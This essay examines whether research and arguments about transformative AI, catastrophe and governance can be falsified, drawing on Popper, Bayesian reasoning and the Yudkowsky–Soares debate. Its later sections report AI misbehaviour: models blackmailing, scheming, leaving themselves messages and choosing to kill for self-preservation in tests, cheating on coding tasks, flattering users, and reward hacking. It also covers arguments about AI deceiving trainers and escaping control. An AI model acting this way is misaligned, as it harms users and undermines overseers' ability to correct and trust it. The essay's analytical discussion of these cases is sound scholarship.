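# Falsifiability and the value of AI governance research on the long-run future

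## What governance research on long-run AI futures claims

AI governance research studies how governments, companies and other institutions shape the way people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns systems already in use. A smaller branch studies transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Its researchers ask who could steer such a change, with what tools, and what warning they might get. The events they write about haven't happened yet, so critics complain that no observation could show much of this work to be wrong. Defenders answer that a plan can be useful even when the forecast behind it is wrong. It helps to look at what the researchers write before taking a side, because they mix several kinds of statement, often on the same page.

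Many AI governance researchers write research agendas, which are organised sets of questions with reasons for pursuing them. An agenda is neither a theory nor a forecast, though most agendas contain some of each.

### An agenda from 2018

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), an early research agenda from the University of Oxford that later agendas still cite, described the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. By advanced AI he loosely meant systems much more capable and more dangerous than those of 2018. He wrote that governance researchers study the institutions around the builders of these systems, including the builders' incentives and how much time they have, while AI safety researchers work on the technical problem of how to build the systems. He called scholarly attention to governance "negligible" at the time. *Cognitive Comparability and the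 Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a large and growing literature, and lab leaders who project superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at all important tasks) within years.

Dafoe motivates the subject with a story in which, a year from now, a leading AI lab sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could reach superhuman ability in "strategic domains" such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. The lab knows that breakthroughs are likely, but not which will come first, how they will interact or how to make the resulting systems safe. Dafoe asks what the lab and governments should do. He describes the governance problem as preparing for that situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI. He calls the story hypothetical and "not implausible" and gives it no probability, so he would not be wrong even if no lab was in that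 position in 2019. The story is useful if it helps identify questions that someone would want answered before the 24 months began.

Those questions fall into three clusters, which Dafoe explains by comparison with building a new city. Work on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. It covers what AI systems might be able to do, how soon, from what inputs, and how much effort it would take to make them safe. Work on AI politics is like studying the residents, developers and businesses who want different things from the city. It covers firms, states and publics, and in particular whether rivalry between them could turn into a race in which they all take too few precautions. Work on ideal governance is like drawing up the city's master plan. It covers what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. He calls this cluster the least developed, both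 in his own document and in the field.

Disclaimers in the preface narrow what Dafoe's agenda asserts. He writes that concentrating on extreme risks does not necessarily imply that extreme outcomes are probable, or even that these risks are the most important ones. He chose them partly because markets are less likely to deal with them, and partly because his intended readers already give priority to extreme stakes. He does not claim authority on every topic, and he declines to rank the questions for the field as a whole. The disclaimers do not cover two claims he makes a few pages later. He forecasts that AI is likely to become superhuman at most important tasks within this century, and he claims, optimistically, that the right institutions could radically reduce the risks he lists and plausibly eliminate them.

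Even the central term, "transformative AI", has no fixed definition. Dafoe quotes a standard based on the industrial revolution but adopts a lower one, "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", to avoid overlooking seemingly small achievements that can grow into large ones. An AI system that upset the balance of power between two states might meet his definition and still fall well short of the industrial revolution, so two people who agreed on every fact could disagree about whether a prediction of transformative AI had come true. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, reports that debates across the field often lack clarity over key terms.

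### Later maps of the field

Dafoe sorted research by subject, whereas *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) sorts it by purpose. Problem-clarifying work tries to establish what Maas calls strategic parameters, which are features of the world that determine which policies make sense, such as how quickly AI will advance or who will deploy it first. Option-identifying work maps the key actors, their levers (actions they could take that would change the course of AI development or use), and how others might influence them. Prescriptive work recommends policies, such as a licensing regime or a pause. For example, how many advanced chips a dangerous system would need is a problem-clarifying question, whether a government could cut off the supply is a question about options, and a draft treaty capping each country's stock would be prescriptive.

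In this scheme, every prescription rests on a view of the problem and the options, so a mistake about the problem carries over into the advice. Maas treats disagreements over the strategic parameters as the cruxes behind rival approaches, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger dispute. He also finds more organised literature on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. He estimates that *Advanced AI Governance* captures at best about 70% of the work on many of these questions because much of it is never published, which means outsiders cannot always find the reasoning behind a proposal to check it.

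Seven years after Dafoe's agenda, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, produced one in a very different temper. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, catalogue about 400 research questions under four scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI:

- Off Switch and Halt: countries jointly build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere, and later use them to hold a moratorium that might last decades.
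- US National Project: the US government races to build superintelligence and to gain control over AI development worldwide.
- Light-Touch: companies carry on much as they do now, with little government intervention.
- Threat of Sabotage: great powers hold each other back by threatening to disrupt any AI project that looks dangerous to them.

A scenario describes a course of events in order to explore its consequences, and its author need not think it likely. Barnett and Scher call their four scenarios illustrative and expect reality to mix them, but they favour one, Off Switch and Halt, and call the other three reckless and dangerous. They rate each scenario on four dangers: loss of control to AI systems, misuse, war, and the lock-in of bad conditions such as a lasting authoritarian regime. They rate Off Switch and Halt low on the first three and middling on lock-in, and the US National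 Project high on everything except misuse. These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement and follow mainly from how they described the scenarios, so they are not independent evidence for Off Switch and Halt.

Barnett and Scher assert that catastrophe is highly probable, whereas Dafoe's preface says only that a focus on catastrophe does not imply this. They refer readers to other papers for the full argument about loss of control. By November 2025, the favoured scenario had become a concrete proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). According to MIRI's summary, the agreement would halt the advance of dangerous capabilities while preserving access to current, safe applications.

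### Six kinds of statement

These agendas consist mostly of questions. A question is neither true nor false, but it can rest on a false assumption, or its answer can make no difference to anyone's decision. Dafoe asks which transformative capabilities could emerge, and in what order. He acknowledges that if AI at some stage improves suddenly and across the board, most of those capabilities will arrive together and much of the work on their order would be unproductive, so he puts the question about sudden progress first.

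Possibility claims state that something could happen without saying how likely it is. Dafoe's list of catastrophic risks includes robust totalitarianism, which could emerge from advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors. To disprove this claim, someone would have to show that such an outcome is impossible, perhaps because no lie detector could ever work well enough or because such a regime would always need the cooperation of people it could not coerce. A century without totalitarianism would not disprove it. Hopeful possibility claims are just as hard to disprove. Dafoe also writes that AI could enable new forms of effective democratic decision-making, and both claims could be true. Together they give a planner two outcomes to consider but no indication of how much weight to give either.

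A conditional prediction offers more to test. It states what will follow if something else happens, without claiming that it will happen. Dafoe offers one about how much performance must be given up to make AI safe. If the loss is small, and a small edge in performance brings little extra money or power, the world is more likely to manage without radical new institutions. If the loss is large, or small edges bring large rewards, governance becomes much harder. The prediction fails if its condition is met but its consequence doesn't follow. For example, safety might require little loss of performance and small edges might bring little reward, yet the world might still need drastic measures to get safe systems. If the condition is never met, the prediction can't be tested directly.

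Some conditional claims can be partly tested earlier, using theoretical models. Dafoe calls it plausible that a technology race grows more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, then asks whether the conclusion is robust. In a footnote, he cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which the race is most intense when the racers are far apart. Hörner's model doesn't refute the claim, partly because intensity and danger are not quite the same, but it shows that the claim depends on assumptions that need to be defended.

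A single outcome cannot disprove a probability estimate such as 10%. Dafoe reports that AI experts saw about a 10% chance within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two, of capabilities that could transform welfare, wealth or power on a scale comparable to the nuclear or even the industrial revolution. If 2028 passes without such capabilities, the outcome will be one that the 10% forecast gave a 90% chance. If they arrive sooner, a 50% forecast would have done better, because it gave that outcome five times the probability, but one case would still be little evidence of how accurate the forecasters are.

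According to Dafoe's footnote, the figures refer to AI that is better than all humans at all tasks, which is a much stricter condition than the one in his main text. Experts who gave 10% to the stricter condition would presumably have given more to the weaker one. Dafoe also warns that the estimates are not especially reliable, since the respondents were not forecasting experts and were not known to be calibrated (a calibrated forecaster's 10% events happen about 10% of the time). Still, a number gives readers something specific to dispute. Barnett and Scher write in their abstract that the default path has a "high likelihood" of catastrophe, and a reader cannot tell how surprised to be if catastrophe fails to come.

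Claims about levers describe what people could do, and claims about indicators describe what they could monitor. The main lever in the MIRI agenda is compute, the advanced chips that run AI workloads. Barnett and Scher give four reasons why governments can use it: large numbers of chips are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and their supply chain is concentrated. Investigators can check all four now, without waiting for superintelligence. The claim that compute is a lever would be wrong if no actor could use it or if using it changed nothing.

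Barnett and Scher take seriously the second danger, that better algorithms may cut the number of chips a dangerous system needs. They accept that research priorities would have to shift substantially if control through chips proved unworkable. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis that estimated "catch-up" algorithmic progress at perhaps 60-fold a year. If that means the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls 60-fold, a job that needs 6,000 chips would need only 100 a year later.

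An indicator is an observable event or measurement used to judge whether a larger event is near or likely. Here, the candidate indicators are precursor capabilities, lesser skills that AI systems might show before they develop dangerous ones. Such an indicator can fail by appearing when no dangerous capability follows, or by not appearing before one arrives. Barnett and Scher write that it is currently unclear whether precursors will always come first.

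The remaining claims are recommendations. Dafoe judges an international agency for AI safety standards "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". The claim that it is feasible is a prediction and could turn out false. The claim that it is worth pursuing is advice, which can be bad because it fails to achieve what its author wanted, costs too much, or overlooks a better option. People with different goals can also disagree about the advice even when they know all the facts.

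A recommendation can be sound even if the forecast behind it is wrong. Barnett and Scher want an Off Switch because they expect the world to need a Halt, largely because they think AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, is hard. In an appendix, they list this among the assumptions that would affect their predictions and plans if substantially wrong. Yet they argue that people who doubt them about alignment should still want the Off Switch, as protection against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities, though they concede some risk that someone would abuse it for authoritarian ends. If they are right about that protection, the switch could be worth building even if their forecast is wrong, whereas a Halt lasting decades probably would not be justified. Evaluating such research therefore requires separating the claims that must be testable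 before anyone relies on them from those that can help people decide well without a correct forecast.

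## What falsifiability requires of a claim

People who dismiss a claim about the future as unfalsifiable are using an idea from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1957) traces the idea to Vienna in 1919, where his friends admired Marx's theory of history and the psychologies of Freud and Adler. Whatever happened seemed to confirm these theories. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler easily explained it without having seen the child. Popper also compares a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who dies trying to save the child. In Adler's terms, the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper concluded that neither case supports the theory, because it fits both equally well.

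Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly shifted away from it, by an amount that astronomers could calculate and then check on photographs taken during an eclipse. If the photographs had clearly shown no shift, Einstein would have been wrong. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. He meant this test to separate science from pseudo-science, not to determine whether a theory is true. He wrote that pseudo-science "may happen to stumble on the truth", and he didn't doubt that much of what Freud and Adler wrote was important.

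### What one observation can refute

The criterion rests on a logical difference between proving a claim and refuting it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it, because the next one might be black. The reverse is true of the claim that there will someday be an X. A single X would prove it, but no finite wait can refute it, because an X might still appear later. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that failing to find a unicorn in one place does not rule out finding one somewhere else.

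In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) calls a theory falsifiable if it contradicts at least one possible basic statement, which is a report that a particular thing exists or happens at a particular place and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the conservation of energy as an example. The law amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, so a report of a working one in a particular place would contradict it.

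By this definition, nobody can falsify "superintelligence will someday arrive", but observing a superintelligence would falsify "superintelligence will never arrive". This difference comes from the wording and doesn't make the second claim better supported. Adding a date makes the first claim falsifiable too. "Superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2040" could be refuted on 1 January 2041, as long as people had agreed on what counts as superintelligence.

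Falsifiability also comes in degrees. The prediction that AI will push unemployment above 15% by 2030 excludes most possible outcomes, whereas almost any outcome would fit the prediction that it will change some jobs by then. Popper held that a successful prediction supports a theory only if, without the theory, people would have expected something else. The 1919 eclipse test of general relativity met this condition. He admitted in a footnote, however, that classical physics could account for about half of the shift in the stars' apparent positions if light behaved like a stream of projectiles, so the size of the shift mattered as well as its existence.

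Popper concluded that science should prefer theories that are improbable in advance, because a theory that asserts more has more ways to be wrong. A government planner also wants claims that could have failed, but because she has to act on them, she needs them to be probably true.

### Failed predictions and what to blame

A failed prediction rarely refutes a single claim because, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out, scientists always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* explains that the astronomers of 1919 were also testing their telescopes and cameras. If the stars had not shifted, at least one assumption would have been false, but the photographs would not have shown which. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine later extended the point to all human knowledge, so a surprising enough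 result could in principle lead people to revise even mathematics or logic. Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, argues that only Duhem's version belongs in the debate about falsification.

Two episodes from the 19th century show how hard it can be to tell whether a failed prediction is the fault of the theory or of another assumption. The orbit of Uranus did not match what Newton's theory seemed to predict. The mathematician Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also failed to match predictions, Le Verrier proposed another planet, which he named Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and astronomers eventually explained Mercury's orbit with Einstein's theory.

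Popper knew about this difficulty. He wrote that no one can conclusively disprove a theory, because its defenders can always blame the experiment, add a convenient hypothesis, redefine a term, or say that a cleverer theorist will resolve the problem later. He therefore supplemented the logic with rules of conduct. The most useful rule is that scientists should accept an added hypothesis only if it makes the whole system easier to test. The Neptune hypothesis meets this rule because Le Verrier calculated where observers should look for the planet.

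The encyclopedia's article on pseudoscience seems too harsh when it objects that falsificationism cannot explain why a rescue like Le Verrier's is sometimes acceptable and sometimes not. His proposals of Neptune and Vulcan were both testable, so Popper's rule permitted both, but observers found only Neptune. The rule doesn't settle, however, how long astronomers should have kept looking for Vulcan before giving up on Newton's theory.

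The same problem would arise in AI governance. Suppose a researcher predicts that a cap on advanced chips will delay some dangerous capability by five years. Governments impose the cap, and the capability arrives two years later. She might blame smuggling, which Popper's rule would allow if she also said where the missing chips or their electricity use should show up. If she said only that governments had not enforced the cap seriously enough, without defining "seriously enough", she would have protected her prediction by making it rule out less.

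### Claims that contain probabilities

Probabilistic claims, such as the expert forecasts that Dafoe reported, raise a further problem because no single outcome strictly contradicts them. The philosopher Elliott Sober asked whether an outcome can falsify a model that makes it improbable but not impossible. *Comment on Falsification* (2012) answers that it can, since otherwise scientists could take a critical attitude only towards trivial claims.

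To test a probabilistic claim, researchers need a convention about how improbable a result must be before they reject the claim. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of 20 unrelated events and only ten of them happen. If his probabilities were right, a result that bad or worse would occur about seven times in a million. The result is logically consistent with his forecasts, but researchers would reject them under any sensible convention.

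The convention works less well for events that happen once. Popper thought that only an effect others could reproduce should overturn a theory, not a few stray observations. The arrival of transformative AI would not be reproducible, so critics would mostly have to check the forecaster's record on other questions, which would test the forecaster's judgement more than the forecast.

### Laudan's verdict and Pigliucci's reply

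Another objection is that the criterion lets in too much. Laudan (1983) pointed out in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* that flat-Earthers, astrologers and Loch Ness monster hunters all count as scientific by Popper's criterion if they can name an observation that would change their minds. "The Earth is flat", for example, is falsifiable. The criterion also leaves the status of "there are atoms" unclear, however good the evidence for atoms, because that statement claims that something exists.

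A December 1981 trial over the teaching of "creation science" in Arkansas schools prompted Laudan's paper. The philosopher Michael Ruse testified that creationism was not science, partly because nobody could falsify it. Laudan thought this was usually the wrong criticism of such doctrines, because people had tested them and found them false.

Popper's partial answer is to distinguish a falsifiable theory from a falsified one, and his rules of conduct tell scientists not to rescue a falsified theory with empty additions. But this answer shifts attention from the form of the claim to the evidence and how people handle it, which is roughly where Laudan wanted it. Laudan argued that testability "entails nothing whatever about belief-worthiness". He found the question of what makes a belief well founded interesting and possibly answerable, but called the question of what makes it scientific "uninteresting"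 and, judging by its history, "intractable". He recommended that philosophers drop the words "pseudo-science" and "unscientific".

Pigliucci replies that Laudan gave up too early. Laudan wanted conditions that every science meets and nothing else does, but Pigliucci argues that many useful concepts can't be defined that way. People recognise games, for example, though nobody can list the conditions that all games and only games satisfy. He proposes placing fields on two scales, empirical support and theoretical soundness. Particle physics is high on both and astrology is low on both. String theory has sophisticated mathematics but no new evidence, while many social sciences have plenty of evidence but incomplete theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) gives him some support, since it reports much more agreement about particular cases than about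 general criteria.

Pigliucci concedes that any way of measuring his two scales would be controversial. Even with good measurements, a field's position on the scales would be weak evidence about any single claim within it. He puts the search for extraterrestrial intelligence low on evidence and calls its theoretical foundations sketchy, and work on long-run AI futures would presumably rank close to it. But that work includes claims about chip supply chains that an investigator could check this year. Laudan's question about what makes a belief well founded is more useful to someone deciding what to believe about AI governance, and it has to be answered separately for each claim.

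### Comparing a claim with its rival

Probability theory supplies a way to answer it. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, reinterprets falsification as a contest between hypotheses, in which one loses when it makes the evidence far less probable than another does. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio: how probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. The rule for using it, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is

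odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI company is hiding dangerous test results. The company then files a required safety report late. The regulator judges that a company hiding such results would have a 60% chance of filing late, and a company hiding nothing would have a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 20% = 3, so the regulator's odds that the company is hiding results rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

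Of 1,000 such companies, 100 would be hiding something, and 60 of those would file late. The other 900 would be hiding nothing, and 180 of them would file late. So 60 of the 240 late reports, or a quarter, would come from companies with something to hide. If the report had come on time, the regulator's estimate would have fallen from 10% to about 5%.

Suppose the chief executive gives a speech praising regulation, and the regulator thinks the probability of such a speech is 0.5 whether or not the company is hiding anything. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her estimate stays at 10%. One observer might see the speech as evidence of good faith and another as a cover-up, much as both drowning cases seemed to support Adler.

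Popper's kind of refutation is the special case in which the evidence could not occur if the claim were true. If companies with something to hide never filed on time, an on-time report would reduce the regulator's 10% estimate to zero. Most evidence is weaker than that, but it can accumulate. A second, independent sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the estimate from 25% to 50%.

The arithmetic also explains why risky predictions support a theory more when they succeed. Imagine ten possible outcomes. A flexible theory can accommodate any of them and gives each a probability of 0.1. A bolder theory gives 0.8 to one outcome and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the other nine. If the favoured outcome occurs, the evidence favours the bold theory by 8 to 1. If any other occurs, it favours the flexible theory by 4.5 to 1. No outcome can show the flexible theory to be badly wrong,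 but none can support it much either. Costa explains in the same way why convenient additions usually make a theory less credible: a theory that could have been adjusted to fit many results gives little probability to the one that occurred. Neptune was an exception because adding the planet made the observed orbit of Uranus much more probable.

Costa's further claim that this approach dissolves Duhem's problem, by making the extra assumptions part of each hypothesis, is too strong. Someone still has to decide how probable the combined hypothesis makes the evidence, and people can disagree about that. A critic might tell the regulator that honest companies are late half the time, which would cut her likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.2. Comparing the hypotheses doesn't settle such disputes, but it makes them about a particular number instead of whether a claim is scientific. Sober proposed a related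 criterion, on which a claim is testable only in contrast with another. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, objects that Sober's restrictions on extra assumptions are partly unjustified and also too weak.

Whether a claim is testable therefore depends on the rival claim it is compared with, because a test requires an observation that is more probable under one than under the other.

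The simplest alternative to any claim is its negation. Suppose "there will someday be an X" and "there will never be an X" start out equally likely, and that if an X is ever coming, it has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year. After 30 years without one, the evidence favours "never" by about 1.8 to 1, so the probability of "someday" has fallen from 50% to about 35%, and the probability of "never" has risen to about 65%. The wait is evidence against "someday" even though it doesn't refute it.

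If no observation could count against the claim that something will happen someday, none could support the claim that it will never happen. A critic who rejects the first claim because nobody can test it, and then treats the second as the safe default, has accepted something equally untested. This applies to anyone who is sure that advanced AI will turn out well or sure that it won't.

### Four complaints in one word

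The word "unfalsifiable" can express at least four complaints, and they call for different responses.

Sometimes the critic means that no observation could ever bear on the claim. Pigliucci mentions creationists who answer the evidence for an old Earth by suggesting that God made the world to look old. If God did this perfectly, every rock would look just as it would on a planet that really was old, so the likelihood ratio would always be 1 and no evidence could count for or against the claim. But a claim that can't be tested now may become testable later. Popper's own example was the theory that the Earth goes round the sun, which made no testable predictions of its own until later astronomers worked out how to test it.

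Other critics who call a claim unfalsifiable mean that the test will come too late, a complaint that matters a great deal in the dispute over AI catastrophe. The claim that a bridge will collapse under a full load is falsifiable, since anyone could fill the bridge with lorries and watch, but if the claim is true, the test causes the disaster. When the evidence will arrive has no bearing on whether the bridge is sound, and neither does calling the warning unfalsifiable. Engineers respond by testing samples of the steel, looking for an earlier observation that is more probable if the bridge is weak than if it is strong. If they can't find one, they have to decide under uncertainty.

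A third complaint is about what a claim's supporters do after it fails. Popper thought that some of Marx's early predictions were testable and had failed, and that his followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. A forecaster who moves the arrival of superintelligence from 2025 to 2028 and then to 2032 is open to the same complaint. So is a sceptic who says that machines will never really reason and redefines "really" every time a machine does what he had ruled out. Such a record is a good reason to trust the person less, and it shows that the earlier versions of the claim were false. But the latest version is a different claim, and superintelligence could still arrive in 2032.

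Finally, the critic may mean that the claim predicts nothing that its rival doesn't. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control and someone who expects people to manage it well may both predict that AI systems will keep getting better at programming, so that improvement wouldn't favor either view. A different observation, such as how often systems disobey instructions when nothing indicates that they are being monitored, could still favor one view if the two people expected different results. This complaint applies to one pair of claims and one set of observations, so it is much narrower than the complaint that no evidence could ever matter.

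These complaints can show that someone is too confident in a claim, but not that the claim is false. Moving from 10% to 95% confidence requires evidence that is 171 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Moving from 10% down to 0.5% requires evidence about 22 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. Anyone at 95% or 0.5% should be able to say which observations led them there, or else argue for starting somewhere other than 10%.

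## Whether arguments for AI catastrophe can be tested

In their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's training methods would have preferences very different from human ones and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied that November, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that nobody could test this theory. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's agenda.) The three founded Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work, so both sides have a stake in the answer.

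### The charge

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory about what current training methods produce should predict something about the systems that those methods have already produced.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no such predictions in their book.
3. When new evidence arrives, they explain afterwards that their theory allowed for it all along.
4. So the theory is, in practice, unfalsifiable.

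Barnett and colleagues concede that it would be unreasonable to demand that a hostile superintelligence already exist, but they do ask for a theory supported by evidence. They found almost no empirical research in the book's main chapter on why AIs would turn out badly. The chapter does contain a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company training an AI called Mink.

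Some readers reject the demand for evidence from today's systems. One wrote, in a reply to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI could presumably think of it too. This is a good argument that deception is possible. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however developers train it, and it is hard to see how reasoning alone could justify that much confidence.

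Defenders sometimes add that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. But the beginner is confident because many other people have lost to such programs. The beginner would also expect to be losing by the middle of the game, which is the kind of intermediate prediction Barnett and colleagues want.

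### Alien drives or human ones

The claim that the book offers no evidence needs qualifying. In an online appendix, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour:

- Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, resorted to blackmail, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
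- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began flattering its users to an extreme degree after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that an "alien drives" theory predicts this behaviour, while the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice does not. Barnett and colleagues answer that every example fits a "human drives" theory better, citing Hitler as an example of what human drives can produce. They also point out that the behaviour is rare.

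Both sides could be right, because they compare the alien-drives theory with different rivals. Suppose someone puts the probability of blackmail in such a test at 40% if AIs have alien drives, 40% if they have human ones, and 5% if niceness comes easily. Blackmail would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by 8 to 1, but would not favour alien drives over human ones. The list is decent evidence against the view that niceness comes easily, but it does little to show whether AIs are alien.

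Only behaviour that humans rarely show can distinguish alien drives from human ones. S.K. proposes some examples in a line-by-line reply on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it, and some Claude models drifted into "spiritual bliss". S.K. adds that Grok's outburst came after its developers told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to that instruction by playing Hitler.

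These are better candidates than blackmail, but people sometimes fall into obsessive mysticism too. A model that learned from human writing will nearly always do something that a human has done or written about, so "human drives" can explain almost anything it does, much as Adler's theory of inferiority could explain almost anything a person did. The term "alien" can be applied just as broadly unless someone says in advance which behaviour would count.

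Some critics of the essay think the distinction doesn't matter. S.K. argues that if AIs do have human drives, aligning them could be as hard as it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that a superintelligent human would be dangerous too, simply because their preferences would differ from everyone else's. Another reader replied that this is a different argument from the one in the book and needs to be evaluated separately. That seems right, because this argument is neither supported by evidence that AIs behave in alien ways nor weakened by evidence that they behave like humans.

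According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic now thinks Opus 4 resorted to blackmail mainly because it was trained on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The company's researchers have tried to correct the problem.

Each side could say it expected this. On Barnett and colleagues' view, the model reproduced what was in its training data, and the developers found the fault and worked on it. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the developers wanted a helpful assistant and also got a disposition they hadn't chosen.

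If Anthropic is right, however, the blackmail supports the pessimists less than it first seemed to. Their case for expecting self-preservation is theoretical. As *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, an AI that stops existing can't achieve its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep itself running. A model that had merely picked up the habits of fictional villains might blackmail people even if that reasoning were wrong. Anthropic's explanation doesn't support the view that good behaviour comes easily to AI either, since ordinary internet text was apparently enough to undermine it.

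The two views differ more over what would happen after the correction. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the correction should usually carry over to unfamiliar situations and stronger models. Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies that it should work in situations like those the developers trained on but be much less reliable elsewhere.

### Predictions made in advance

Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither language models nor how easily developers could make such capable systems behave in a friendly way. They say the two have nevertheless always described their theory as compatible with the new evidence. Barnett and colleagues don't quote an earlier prediction that failed, so their argument supports the charge that the theory was vague more than the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares rewrote it.

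An older LessWrong exchange tests the complaint in more detail. It appears under *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a post about how an AI company might stake its reputation on a claim about safety. A user called 1a3orn asked people who fear catastrophe to make surprising, falsifiable predictions about something other than the catastrophe. Another user replied that they already had. About ten years earlier, when many people disagreed, they had said that:

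- human-level AI would arrive within our lifetimes, perhaps in ten to twenty years;
- there would probably not be another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding;
- advanced AI would act as an agent and not just as a tool;
- it would be one general system and not a collection of specialised ones;
- companies and nations would race to build it and sacrifice safety along the way.

These were risky predictions, and the ones about agents and general systems look good now that single models carry out long tasks in many fields. But a third user pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is an optimist about AI, had published the main ones in the 1990s. If optimists and pessimists both expected powerful general agents, the arrival of such agents is evidence against people who didn't expect them, but it doesn't help decide between Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

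A similar problem affects the credit that some people give MIRI for foreseeing how today's models misbehave. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay traced one example to work that predates MIRI: reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers reported in 1998 that they had rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but hadn't penalised it for riding away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. Anyone who knew the field could have predicted that later systems would exploit their rewards too.

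The user who had listed the successful predictions also argued that falsifiability is relative, using the example of a dog in a burning room. The prediction that the fire will grow and kill the dog can be tested against the prediction that the fire will go out. It can't be tested until late on against the prediction that the fire will grow but the dog will somehow survive. The user concluded that falsifiability is also symmetric. If pessimists and optimists expect the same observations for now, neither theory is testable against the other, and an optimist who calls only the pessimist's theory unfalsifiable is using the word as a "rhetorical cudgel".

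1a3orn was not persuaded, arguing that before people moved into bunkers to escape an asteroid, they would want the person warning them to say where in the sky it would appear. Similarly, someone who is over 99% sure of doom because of a deep understanding of intelligence should be able to use that understanding to predict something else first. Failing to do so would be a warning sign, in 1a3orn's view, even if some optimists reasoned just as badly.

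The symmetry claim is correct for likelihood ratios but not for falsifiability in Popper's stricter sense, in which a claim can be falsifiable while its negation is not. The book's title meets that stricter standard fairly well, because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence and people survived.

If the two theories have predicted the same things so far, though, the evidence doesn't justify confidence in either. It couldn't have moved anyone to 99% or 1%, so people at both extremes must be relying on the probabilities they started with.

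Barnett and colleagues defend a low starting point with a story about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence. The reasoning works for coworkers because people have shared food countless times and very rarely poisoned anyone, but there is no comparable record for minds more capable than ours.

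Yudkowsky and Soares start much higher because they think most goals that could make an AI act friendly would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them. This matters only if training is likely to produce one of the bad goals, and to argue that it is, they compare training to evolution. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who like ice cream, which would have been hard to predict.

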